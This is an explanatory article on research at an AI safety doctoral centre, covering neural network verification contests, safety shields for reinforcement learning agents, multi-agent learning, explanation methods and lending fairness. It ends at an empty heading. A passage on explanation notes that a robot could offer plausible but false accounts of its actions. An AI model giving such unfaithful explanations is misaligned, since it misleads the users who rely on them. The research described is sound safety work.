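This formula is linear in t. A verifier can place it in front of the network so that the only input is the number t, instead of thousands of pixels. It can also split the range of t, for example into weak and strong blur, whereas splitting pixel by pixel would be far too slow.

Rotations and shifts are harder to describe. If a picture consists of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. Any box around the original that includes the shifted picture therefore includes every possible picture, and no useful classifier is robust on that box. A verifier has to work with the angle or the distance moved instead, as it does with t for blur, but the pixels depend on the angle in a more complicated way than they depend on t.

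Ben Batten studies this geometric robustness and a different kind of guarantee that uses Lipschitz constants (STAI CDT's *Ben Batten*). A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a network's scores can change. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no score changes by more than Lε. If the top score leads the next by a margin m, the top score can fall by at most Lε and another can rise by at most Lε, so the answer can't change while 2Lε is less than m. With a margin of 4 and L = 10, the network is robust for any ε below 0.2. A single constant for the whole network covers every input, but it has to allow for the steepest change anywhere, so it may guarantee very little for a typical picture.

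Atri Sharma's work on robust XGBoost ensembles was presented at the UAI conference in 2025. XGBoost is a widely used program that builds many decision trees and adds up their outputs. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is above 140, so a tiny change in a reading near the threshold can make the output jump. Sharma came to verification after applying machine learning to healthcare, where experts distrusted the models partly because their predictions were fragile (STAI CDT).

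Trees are difficult to verify for the same reason as the two ReLUs. Suppose one tree gives −1 when x is above 0.5 and +1 otherwise, while a second does the opposite, so their sum is always 0. A verifier that adds each tree's lowest output gets −2, which would need x to be both above and below 0.5. The verifier can rule out such contradictions by comparing the trees' conditions, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of trees.

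### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Since 2020 researchers have compared their tools in a yearly contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 per cent. Like VeriNet, it combines linear bounds with splitting, but it runs on graphics processors and uses several newer ways of tightening the bounds.

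An AI-written verifier came close to matching it. Researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude, mostly the Opus 4.8 model, write Vibecheck over two months, and it took second place, settling 3,108 questions with no wrong answers. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A proof from a faulty verifier can't be relied on, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean does for mathematical proofs.

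The largest network in the contest was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it. Some claims covered changes to only one pixel, while others covered changes to all 150,528 input values. The proofs apply only to selected pictures, so they fall well short of a general guarantee, but the network is far larger than those Henriksen could verify in 2020.

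A network's size doesn't reliably show how hard it is to verify, though. The contest also included two vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models. Their designers had deliberately kept them shallow and narrow, with at most 76,000 parameters, but α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 claims about them, for changes of one brightness level. Transformers contain more kinds of non-linear steps than ReLU networks, and each kind needs its own bounds. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 claims, but this needs confirmation. The benchmark left out most cases with known counterexamples, so it can't reliably expose a verifier that accepts false claims, and ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the contest.

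The training method also matters. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, a method that Lomuscio helped to develop. One classified 83.54 per cent of the test pictures correctly, and for 66.04 per cent α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was right and stayed the same under changes of two brightness levels. Those changes are ten times the largest for which VeriNet had proved anything about its biggest network, which had nearly the same accuracy. For changes of eight levels, which a person might just notice, a similar network had an accuracy of 57.19 per cent and a provable share of 35.49 per cent. Across six such networks, 5 per cent of 60,000 questions were still unresolved after more than 16 minutes each.

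The results were worse for road signs. Three networks that read them were built from units that store only +1 or −1, to save memory and energy. No tool proved any of the 45 robustness claims about these networks. α,β-CROWN refuted 36, and the other nine remained unresolved.

Frontier language models are far larger than any of these networks. Their developers seldom publish their sizes, but GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. That is nearly 1,300 times as many as VGGNet16 and more than two million times as many as the vision transformers, which are the fairer comparison. A chatbot also runs its network once for each fragment of text it writes, so a proof about one run would cover only one fragment of an answer. NeuralSAT's developers have begun work on methods for large GPT-type models, but no entry in the 2026 contest came near that scale. Brückner's remark that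 existing algorithms can't verify large state-of-the-art networks (STAI CDT's *Benedikt Brückner*) still holds.

### Is robustness worth proving?

Local robustness concerns only whether a network's answer is stable around the pictures somebody chose to check, so a network that answers "stop" to every picture is perfectly robust but useless. A project led by Ekaterina Komendantskaya of Heriot-Watt University, with Guy Katz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, called the underlying difficulty "the problem of the missing spec" (Imperial College London). Without a written description of what a stop sign looks like, nobody can fully define what it would mean for the network to be correct.

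Verifiers have a good answer to the objection about a network that always outputs "stop". The 66.04 per cent above is a certified accuracy, which counts a picture only if the network classifies it correctly and the proof succeeds, so a constant output would score badly. Verifiers can also point out that robustness is a minimum requirement. If a network reads a sign correctly but misreads an almost identical picture, that is a fault whatever else the full specification should contain.

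Their stronger reply is that the same tools can prove other properties. VeriNet was limited to local robustness, but DeepSplit accepts any combination of linear conditions on the outputs, so it could handle questions about ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation. A specification might require that a network never give a particular piece of advice in a given range of situations. When researchers first posed these questions, some runs took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 questions within a limit of about two minutes per question, proving 139 claims and refuting 47.

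Another benchmark covers control tasks with two to six variables. Its twelve claims apply to every state in a bounded range, so nobody has to pick example inputs. Three tools settled all twelve. Other tests in the contest check whether predictions for a power grid break physical limits by more than a set tolerance.

These wider specifications are possible because the inputs are physical quantities such as distance, speed and electrical load, and engineers already know which outcomes would be dangerous. They have no comparable knowledge to build on when the inputs are pixels or words. The contest's language benchmark, safeNLP, shows how much a specification for text has to leave out. Its designers took questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, reworded them without changing the meaning, and used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. They then drew the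 smallest box around each sentence's rewordings and tested whether a small classifier gave the right answer everywhere in the box.

The two best tools settled all 1,080 claims, of which 418 were true. But the proofs cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produced the numbers. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. And a counterexample inside the box may not match any sentence a person could write.

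## How do its students keep learning agents within limits?

A reinforcement learning agent usually learns that an action is harmful by taking it. Suppose the delivery robot on the six-cell floor has no table of moves and receives a reward only when it reaches cell 6. The routes through cell 2 and cell 4 both take three moves, so the reward doesn't favour the safe one until the robot has slid down the stairs. The designer can add a penalty for falling, but it has no effect before the first fall, and a robot that slides only once in a thousand trips learns from it slowly.

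A common method limits the average number of safety violations and adjusts the penalty for them until the agent stays within that limit. The agent can still commit occasional violations. A shield checks each action before the agent takes it. The original shields needed a description of every move relevant to safety, which designers rarely have for a new environment.

### Simulating the future

Alexander Goodall, a PhD student at Imperial, worked on a shield that learns this description itself. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), supported by the centre's grant, presents a method called AMBS. It needs only a label for each state the agent meets, indicating whether that state breaks a rule.

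AMBS first uses the agent's experience to train a world model, a neural network that predicts what each action will lead to. Goodall and Belardinelli used an existing world model, DreamerV3, and added an output that predicts violations. AMBS then trains two policies, or ways of choosing actions, inside this model. The task policy is trained to collect as much reward as possible, and the backup policy is trained only to avoid violations.

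When the task policy proposes an action, the shield uses the world model to simulate several hundred futures that begin with that action and continue under the task policy. If a large enough share of these futures contain no violation, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses another. Whatever happens next becomes training data for the world model.

A shield that doesn't look far enough ahead detects danger too late, like the one-step checker on the six-cell floor. An earlier method searched possible paths in the game's own simulator and became very slow even at five steps. AMBS simulates only 15 steps, because errors in its learned model build up. Another trained network then estimates the danger beyond that point, which extends the look-ahead to 30 steps.

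### How many futures are enough?

The share of safe futures in a sample is only an estimate of the true probability of staying safe. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the estimate from m futures is wrong by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). Keeping that chance below δ requires

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.05 with 99 per cent confidence, ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01. Dividing ln(200), about 5.298, by 0.005 gives 1,059.7, so the shield needs 1,060 futures. The number doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is, but halving ε quadruples it.

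This bound holds only if the simulated futures follow the true dynamics. For a learned model, Goodall and Belardinelli allow half of ε for the model's errors and half for sampling. That raises the number of futures required to 2 ln(2/δ)/ε², or 4,239 in the same example. At every step of an n-step look-ahead, the model's probabilities for the next state can be wrong by at most ε/n.

That allowance is twice as large as it should be. If ε = 0.09 and n = 30, the permitted error is 0.003 per step. If the real system never fails and the model adds a 0.3 per cent chance of failure at each step, the model predicts an 8.6 per cent chance of failure within 30 steps. In the proof, the model's errors can add at most 4.5 percentage points. Limiting the error per step to ε/(2n) corrects this.

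The paper's experiments simulated 512 futures per check, which would give 99.95 per cent confidence in each estimate if the simulations used the true dynamics. When they use a learned model, the theorem guarantees only about 75 per cent confidence, and only if the model's error stays below 0.15 per cent per step, which is hard to confirm for a video game.

For small environments, another of the paper's theorems gives the number of tries that makes a model accurate enough. With |S| states, |A| actions and a permitted error of α, the agent must try each action it uses in a state at least

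(|S|²/α²) · ln(2|A||S|/δ)

times. On the six-cell floor, with four actions, α = 0.005 and δ = 0.01, that is 12.2 million tries. If one try in a thousand on the slippery cell ends on the stairs, the robot falls about 12,000 times while learning to avoid falls. The formula covers the worst case, and a designer who knows that only two cells can follow needs little more than a million tries. Still, the data that make a shield reliable have to come from somewhere, and an agent that collects them in the real world takes the risks the shield should prevent.

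### Results on five Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five Atari games for which earlier researchers had supplied safety labels. The shield accepted an action only if at least 99 per cent of its simulated futures were safe. They compared it with DreamerV3 alone and with a version of DreamerV3 that learned from penalties. Each agent took 10 million steps per game, with these total violations:

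| Game | What counts as a violation | No shield | Penalties | AMBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kung Fu Master | Losing energy or a life | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Double Dunk | Leaving the court, or shooting before clearing the ball | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Seaquest | Being hit, running out of oxygen, or surfacing without a diver | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |
| Assault | Being hit or overheating | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
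| Enduro | Crashing the car | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |

The reduction in violations compared with DreamerV3 alone ranges from 97 per cent in Kung Fu Master to 21 per cent in Enduro. In Enduro, IQN and Rainbow, two game-playing agents with no safety mechanism, had fewer violations than AMBS. The shield didn't lower scores in these games, and in Seaquest the best score rose from 4,860 to 145,550. Goodall and Belardinelli think this is because similar play satisfies the rules and raises the score, which won't be true everywhere.

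They ran each agent only once per game, so the smaller differences could be luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the Kung Fu Master result, which is much larger. But even there the agent broke the rules more than 10,000 times, which is tolerable in a game but not in a factory. The count is high partly because AMBS learns everything from scratch and so guarantees little early in training.

### Which guarantees survive a learned model?

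Later work from the same group specifies more exactly what a shield can guarantee. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes known dynamics. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses one method for three levels of knowledge. If the designer knows the transition probabilities, the risk of a violation stays below a chosen limit from the first step of training. If the agent estimates them from data, the same limit holds with high probability, but only after the agent has tried every action in every state enough times. Without any model, the guarantee holds only as the agent's estimates converge. *ProSh* (2025) gives a similar guarantee without a model, with an error that shrinks as the agent's estimate of the danger improves.

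RECREG limits the total risk over a whole run. A limit of 1 per cent over 100 steps, split evenly, allows 0.01 per cent per step. It can also enforce rules that depend on earlier events, because it tracks how far each rule has progressed. In the game Seaquest, for example, one rule required an agent with a diver aboard to surface within 30 steps. Averaged over five runs of the game, a version of RECREG built on DreamerV3 scored higher than AMBS and had a low rate of violations. For neural networks of this kind, however, the guarantee again depends on an accurate world model.

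A shield can also account for uncertainty in probabilities estimated from data. Suppose the robot has crossed the slippery cell 100 times without sliding. The simplest estimate of the probability of a slide is zero, and a shield using that estimate will let the robot cross. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from zero to 3.6 per cent, which includes the true value of 0.1 per cent. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build shields using the worst value in every such interval. If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, the safety limit holds during and after training.

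They tested this on two versions each of three small environments, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state. The robust shields met their safety limits, while shields built on single estimates often missed theirs when data were scarce. The robust shields' caution lowered rewards at first, and in a slippery version of Pacman the intervals were initially too wide to build any shield. The samples came from a simulator, so the agent didn't have to take risks to collect them, but a designer without a simulator would need another safe source of data.

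In continuous control, a trusted backup controller can help keep a learning agent safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) starts with a simple backup controller and a region in which it is known to keep the system safe. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, predicts where the system could be after each step. A shield allows the agent's action only if the backup controller could then return the system to that region, despite the uncertainty.

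By the end of training, the shielded agent committed no safety violations in any of ten control tasks, though it committed some early on, before the model was well calibrated. In one obstacle course, a rival agent trained with penalties scored 34.2 against the shielded agent's 22.9 but broke the safety rule every time. In the tenth task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward. The shield intervened at every step, so its simple controller kept the robot safe and the learned policy contributed nothing. The robot earned the full bonus for staying upright but nothing for moving forward.

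Jessica Lally is similarly cautious about inferring what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. For example, if a robot slides half the time when it drives fast and a quarter of the time when it drives slowly, and it has just slid while driving fast, the probability that it would also have slid at the lower speed could be anything from zero to 50 per cent. The answer depends on whether the same patches of floor cause both kinds of slide. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), presented at the CLeaR conference, uses such ranges so that the conclusion doesn't depend on a single assumed causal model. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) covers the case where limited data make the probabilities uncertain too.

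### Shields for several agents

Agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) starts with an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the result is unsafe only if both choose 1. The team earns most when the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. Separate shields must guard against any choice the other agent might make, so each forbids 1, and the team loses its best option. If the second agent's shield commits it to 0, the first agent's shield can safely permit 1.

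Omar Adalat is an affiliated student of the centre, according to Imperial College London's *Omar Adalat*. In the method, a contract is a set of commitments. Commitments may depend on each other in a circle, so the program has to check them together. It starts with a list of every state in which no commitment has been broken. For each state, it looks for a set of permitted actions for every agent such that all combinations of those actions lead only to states still on the list. If no such sets exist, it removes the state. It repeats this until the list stops changing. If the starting state is still on the list and the commitments together imply the overall safety rule, the agents can act separately without breaking that rule.

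In one test, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Unless the holders commit to staying, the runner's shield must keep it away from the doors, since either holder might leave. Once the holders' shields keep them on their plates, the runner can go through. During training, the system tries different certified contracts and favours those that yield more reward. It switches contracts only between episodes so that the proof still holds.

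Adalat and colleagues tested contracts in six environments. In three of them, including a robot warehouse, separate shields couldn't enforce the chosen rule without commitments. In the largest cases, the program examined up to 12,001 candidate contracts and certified up to 390. The resulting guarantee allows no probability of failure and doesn't require trust in the learning algorithm. However, someone must supply a finite, exact model of the moves that matter for safety, which AMBS was designed to do without.

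### When does learning settle down?

Agents that learn together also change one another's environment. For example, three agents in a ring might each choose A or B and earn 1 point if their choice differs from the next agent's. With only two options, at least one agent always matches the next. It can gain by switching, but then the agent behind it matches and wants to switch too. If they take turns, the switching never stops. In more complicated games, learning may be chaotic, so that a tiny difference at the start leads to very different behaviour later. Testing such agents one day may reveal little about how they'll act the next.

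Aamal Hussain, whose work the centre partly funded, studied when learning agents settle at an equilibrium. In smooth Q-learning, each agent estimates the value of every action and chooses each one with a probability proportional to e^(value/T). The number T sets the rate of exploration, from nearly always picking the action with the highest estimated value when T is small to choosing almost at random when T is large. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) proves that in any game, enough exploration makes the agents settle at a single equilibrium.

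In the ring, that equilibrium is for every agent to choose at random. Under the usual equations for this kind of learning, small departures from the equilibrium die out if T is above 1/4 and grow if T is below 1/4. But agents that choose at random earn an average of 1.5 points between them, less than the 2 points earned by agents that keep taking turns to switch. Hussain and colleagues also give a general condition under which agents that never settle do better than they would at the equilibrium. A designer may still accept the lower reward because predictable agents are easier to check.

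*Beyond Strict Competition* (2023) examines approximate convergence, where agents get close to an equilibrium without reaching it exactly. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) studies games on networks, including a three-agent game of mismatching, and measures how the boundary between stable and unstable learning varies with the number of agents.

### How much must agents share?

Agents may also settle on behaviour that is bad for all of them. Richard Willis, whose research the centre and a BT studentship supported, studied a remedy in which agents agree beforehand to give each other part of their rewards. Take a game in which each of two agents can cooperate or defect:

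| Choices | Rewards in the game | After each gives half to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0 and 5 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 5 and 0 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Without sharing, an agent always earns more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both agents therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. If each agent gives the other half its reward, cooperating earns 3 instead of 2.5 against a cooperator and 2.5 instead of 1 against a defector, so cooperating is always the better choice.

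The agents could share less of their reward. If each keeps a fraction s and gives the rest to the other, defecting against a cooperator earns 5s, which is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation when s is at most 0.6. Cooperating against a defector earns 5(1 − s), which is at least the 1 from mutual defection when s is at most 0.8. Both conditions must hold, so each agent can keep up to 60 per cent. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) call this limit the symmetrical self-interest level and give an algorithm for the general case, in which agents may give different amounts to different partners.

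Their results for larger groups depend on who affects whom. In one example, each agent can pay 1 into a pot that doubles the money and divides it equally among n agents. If each agent keeps part of its reward and splits the rest evenly among the others, contributing pays only if the part it keeps is at most 2/n. That limit is half in a group of four but only 2 per cent in a group of a hundred. In another example, each agent can spend 1 to give its neighbour 3. Cooperation then pays if everyone passes a quarter of their reward to the agent that helps them, however large the group is.

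The method requires agents to keep the agreement, which companies could put in a legal contract, but the agents don't have to care about one another. It also assumes that agents can transfer rewards, as they can money, and that each agent works out what is best for itself. Both assumptions may fail for an agent trained to follow instructions.

### Agents without safety labels

Shields are harder to apply to agents built on language models. An oxygen level of zero in Seaquest is easy to label as a violation, but no similar measurement shows when an agent answering a company's email has misled someone or shared confidential information. Nobody can list in advance every state that agent might reach, either.

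The objection is weaker for actions that software can recognise than for the meaning of what the agent writes. A program can tell whether the agent is about to delete a file, spend more than £100 or send a document outside the company. It can also enforce rules about order, such as asking for confirmation before any deletion, much as RECREG tracks whether a diver is aboard. Such an agent may also have an easier backup than a robot on a slippery floor, since it can often stop and ask a person.

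A developer could train a classifier to label the rest, but the shield's guarantee would then be about the classifier's labels, and the sampling bound doesn't cover mistakes in them. If the classifier accepts a certain kind of misleading email, it will accept that kind in all 4,239 simulated futures, and simulating more won't reveal the error.

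## What has it found about explanation, argument and fairness?

The centre wants AI systems to deserve the confidence of the average user, who is unlikely to read a proof but may reasonably ask why a system made a decision and whether it treats people fairly. The centre's students have studied both questions, some with formal models of argument and others with questionnaires, lending data or large batches of tests.

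### Which arguments stand?

Computational argumentation represents claims and the attacks and supports between them, and computes which claims stand. In the simplest version, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, an argumentation framework is a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Take three arguments about a loan:

- a: The bank should grant the loan.
- b: The applicant missed a payment last year.
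- c: The missed payment was the bank's own mistake.

Here b attacks a, and c attacks b. A cautious rule accepts an argument only if arguments already accepted defeat all its attackers. Nothing attacks c, so it is accepted. It defeats b, the only objection to a, so a is accepted too. If the bank then finds a record showing that it made no mistake, that record becomes a fourth argument, d, which attacks c. Now d and b are accepted, and a is rejected. An applicant can see from the diagram that the decision depends on the bank's record, and can dispute it.

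A bipolar framework also includes supports, and many versions give each argument a strength between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it. An argument should never become stronger when an attacker is added or weaker when a supporter is added.

Kori, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, let agents disagree about whether an argument is an attack or a support. In their example, two agents discuss whether to eat at a pizzeria, and each will agree to go if the proposal's strength reaches 0.6. One starts at 0.75 because the place is highly recommended, and the other at 0.25 because the pizza has pineapple on it. When the second agent mentions the pineapple, the first, which likes pineapple, records it as a support. They don't agree on whether to go, but the diagram shows that they differ over the pineapple. Had both counted it as an attack,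 the first agent's score might have fallen below 0.6, and they would have agreed to go elsewhere.

### A debate about a picture

Avinash Kori, whose work the centre partly funded, used these exchanges to explain image classifiers. One agent argues for the class that the classifier chose and another argues for the runner-up, both using visual patterns as their arguments.

The method first builds a codebook for each class, a list of typical patterns the classifier detects in pictures of that class. It also trains a simplified copy of the classifier that works only with these patterns. The agents are neural networks that learn which patterns to put forward through reinforcement learning, with a reward for confidence in their own side.

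In a debate, the agents take turns adding one pattern at a time. The agent that receives a pattern records it as a support if its own confidence in the classifier's choice rises, or as an attack if that confidence falls. The debate ends when the agents agree or when new patterns add little to the earlier ones. A user sees two rows of highlighted image regions, one for each agent.

Kori and colleagues tested the method on pictures of animal and human faces, using four measures. Correctness is the share of pictures that the simplified copy classifies correctly. Completeness is the share for which the copy, given only the patterns from the debate, gives the same answer as the original classifier. Consensus is the share of debates that end in agreement, and the persuasion rate is the share in which the opponent comes round to the proponent's original view. For one type of network, DenseNet-121,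 the main results were as follows, in per cent:

| Pictures | Classifier's training | Classifier's accuracy | Correctness | Completeness | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Correct labels | 96 | 78 | 99 | 24 |
| Animals | A tenth of labels switched | 47 | 71 | 91 | 44 |
| Animals | None (random weights) | 32 | 55 | 72 | 26 |
| Humans | Correct labels | 92 | 96 | 96 | 42 |
| Humans | A tenth of labels switched | 61 | 91 | 100 | 54 |
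| Humans | None (random weights) | 48 | 53 | 97 | 9 |

The researchers compared these scores with those of established methods such as LIME, which estimates how much each part of a picture contributed to the answer. None of those methods scored above 74 per cent for completeness in any row. The debates also scored highest for correctness in every row except the last.

Consensus was higher for the classifiers trained with some wrong labels than for those trained with only correct ones. Kori and colleagues had expected this, because wrong labels put patterns from one class into another's codebook, and the agents then accept each other's arguments more easily. Agreement between the agents can therefore be a sign of mislabelled training data.

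The correctness figures are weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the classifier decides. A copy explains the classifier less well if it is right about pictures that the classifier gets wrong. For human faces with switched labels, the copy was right about 91 per cent of the pictures and the classifier about 61 per cent. If both figures use the same test labels, the two must have disagreed on at least 30 per cent of the pictures.

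Completeness is a more relevant measure because it compares the copy with the classifier. But the agents draw their patterns from the codebooks of the classifier's top two classes, so the choice of codebooks already reveals part of the answer. The researchers didn't test whether people understood the debates. They suggest working with subject experts to find out what the patterns mean.

### When should a robot explain itself?

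Lennart Wachowiak asked people what they wanted to hear from a robot. *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), which Wachowiak wrote with two undergraduate interns and three other colleagues, reports a study with 186 participants. The team registered its plan before collecting the data. Each participant watched 16 videos, which Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024), in *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses*, list under seven types of situation. Four videos showed the robot succeeding. The other six types had two videos each:

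- The robot made an error, such as throwing a box off the table while trying to grasp it.
- It couldn't do the task, for example because some crisps were too high to reach.
- It was uncertain about a location or a path.
- It succeeded inefficiently, with slow and unnecessary movements.
- It broke a social norm, for example by driving between two people in conversation.
- It met an unforeseen obstacle, such as an out-of-order sign on a door.

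After each video, participants rated six possible responses from 1 to 5. The robot could apologise, explain why it had acted as it did, say what was happening, say what it would do next, ask for help, or carry on without comment. Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except ordinary success. The other responses were useful in far fewer situations. The team found no significant correlation between participants' preferences and personal factors, such as their general attitude to robots.

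A designer could reasonably conclude that a robot should explain its failures and surprises but not its routine deliveries. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a study from outside the centre, supports this. Its participants wanted short explanations when the robot surprised them. However, people in Wachowiak's study only watched videos. Someone waiting for a robot to move out of the way might prefer it to move first and explain later.

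To explain itself at the right time, a robot has to detect when something has gone wrong. Wachowiak and Peter Tisnikar, another student at the centre, recorded people's gaze as they played a cooking game with an AI agent. Players looked at the agent more when it made mistakes, and looked around the kitchen when they didn't know what to do. Wachowiak trained classifiers on these gaze patterns to detect confusion and errors (STAI CDT, *Lennart Wachowiak contributes to IEEE and Springer journals*, 2025). This avoids interrupting players with questions, but each new setting or group of users may need its own data.

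A general-purpose language model might avoid that cost. For *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (2024), Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues gave several models written descriptions of the 16 videos and prompted them to rate the same six responses. GPT-4's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with people's, where 1 would mean the same order. But it rated two of the responses, saying what was happening and saying what came next, an average of 1.8 points higher than people did, so a robot that followed its ratings would talk too much.

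When the researchers gave a version of GPT-4 frames from the videos instead of descriptions, the correlation fell to 0.57, and the model described only half the videos correctly. Newer models have replaced both versions, so these scores are a poor guide to what a robot could do now. A robot needs both to see what happened and to choose a response, and the comparison still helps to separate these two abilities.

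### Persuasive or faithful?

Wachowiak's participants said whether they wanted an explanation, but not whether they could tell a true one from a false one, so a robot could meet their wishes with a plausible but false story. Suppose a bank's neural network refuses everyone from one postcode area. In the test data, everyone from that area earns under £20,000 and everyone else earns more. An explanation method that builds a simplified copy of the network might produce the rule "refuse anyone who earns under £20,000". The copy matches the network on every test case, and most applicants would find the rule easy to accept. But an applicant who gets a better-paid job and applies again from the same address will be refused again.

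So even at 100 per cent completeness, the copy may give the same answers as the original for different reasons. The bank could find the error by changing the income on an application but not the postcode, then running the original network again. But repeating this for every input and combination of inputs soon becomes impractical, and some combinations may never occur in real life.

Symbolic systems have a clear advantage in explaining their choices. A belief-desire-intention robot stores its beliefs, goals and plans as explicit statements, and chooses its actions by reasoning over them. If it puts down a stack of plates because it can't open the dishwasher with its hands full, it can report the belief that led to the action. The explanation is faithful because the program used that belief to make the choice, although the belief may be false. A language model's explanation of its own answer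 is more text from the same network, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the network produced the answer.

An argumentation framework has the same advantage if the system makes its decision by evaluating the framework. In the loan example, c is the actual reason b fails. Kori's debates take place after the classifier has decided, so their faithfulness depends on the simplified copy. That is probably unavoidable when explaining an existing neural network in terms of arguments, but it means the debate is a hypothesis about the classifier that still needs testing.

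### When a fairer lender does harm

Mackenzie Jorgensen studied methods that make a machine-learning model treat two groups more equally. Researchers usually judge such methods by whether the gap between the groups shrinks. In *Not So Fair*, Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues (2023) also asked whether the disadvantaged group ended up better off.

They used American credit scores from 2003 to generate 100,000 loan applicants, 12 per cent of them Black and 88 per cent White. Each had a race, a credit score from 300 to 850, and a label showing whether the person would repay. Only 34 per cent of the Black applicants would. The researchers trained four standard types of model to predict repayment, then retrained them with two algorithms from Fairlearn, Microsoft's fairness toolkit. The algorithms, Exponentiated Gradient and Grid Search, look for the best balance between accuracy and a chosen fairness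 constraint. Exponentiated Gradient reduced the gaps much further, so the team used it for the main results. For a decision tree, the gaps in percentage points were:

| Constraint | What should be equal for both groups | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants who get a loan | 49.4 | 0.5 |
| Equality of opportunity | Share of future repayers who get a loan | 23.8 | 1.9 |
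| False positive rate parity | Share of future defaulters who get a loan | 20.4 | 0.3 |
| Equalised odds | Shares of both future repayers and future defaulters who get a loan | 23.8 | 3.8 |
| Error rate parity | Share of applicants the model judges wrongly | 4.5 | 1.2 |

This was a success by the usual standard, because the gaps nearly disappeared and the tree's accuracy fell from 88 per cent to no lower than 85.

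To measure the effect on applicants, Jorgensen and colleagues added 75 points to the credit score of each borrower who repaid and took 150 from each who defaulted. If a borrower repays with probability p, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. Lending to people with a lower chance of repaying therefore reduces the group's average score, even though each of them gets a loan.

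Suppose a bank lends to 20 of 100 Black applicants, and 17 repay. Repaying raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so the group gains 825 points in total. To match its approval rate for White applicants, the bank lends to 40 more Black applicants, of whom 15 repay. These extra loans lower the borrowers' scores by a total of 2,625 points, so the group as a whole loses 1,800. The number of Black applicants with damaged credit rises from 3 to 28.

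In the experiments, the models raised Black applicants' average score when there was no fairness constraint. Imposing demographic parity, equality of opportunity, false positive rate parity or equalised odds made the average effect on them worse, and in most cases negative. Demographic parity was the most harmful. Error rate parity left Black applicants about as well off as before, probably because it had the smallest gap to close. The effect on White applicants was strongly positive in every case.

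These results depend on the penalty for default. The team also tried an average gain and loss of 100 points each, which lowers the break-even probability to one half. Only demographic parity then produced an average loss, but the other three harmful constraints were still worse than having no constraint. With a gain of 150 and a loss of 75, the differences shrank, though demographic parity remained the worst.

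More balanced training data didn't solve the problem either. The researchers made eight further datasets in which Black applicants were more numerous, more likely to repay, or both. When Black applicants were the majority, the constrained models had almost the same effect as the unconstrained ones. But when the researchers tested the models on a population like the original one, the effect on Black applicants mostly stayed the same or got worse.

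The measure favours cautious lending because it counts refused applicants as unaffected, although someone who would have repaid may lose the chance to buy a home or start a business. Constraints that increase lending might therefore score better on a fuller measure. The models also used only each applicant's race and credit score, whereas a real bank could use income and debts to identify more of the people who would repay. Jorgensen concluded, in STAI CDT's *Mackenzie Jorgensen presents paper at AIES 2023* (2024), that fairness is not "a box checking exercise" and that the choice of method must take account of what happens to people afterwards.

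### Can a fairness method break the law?

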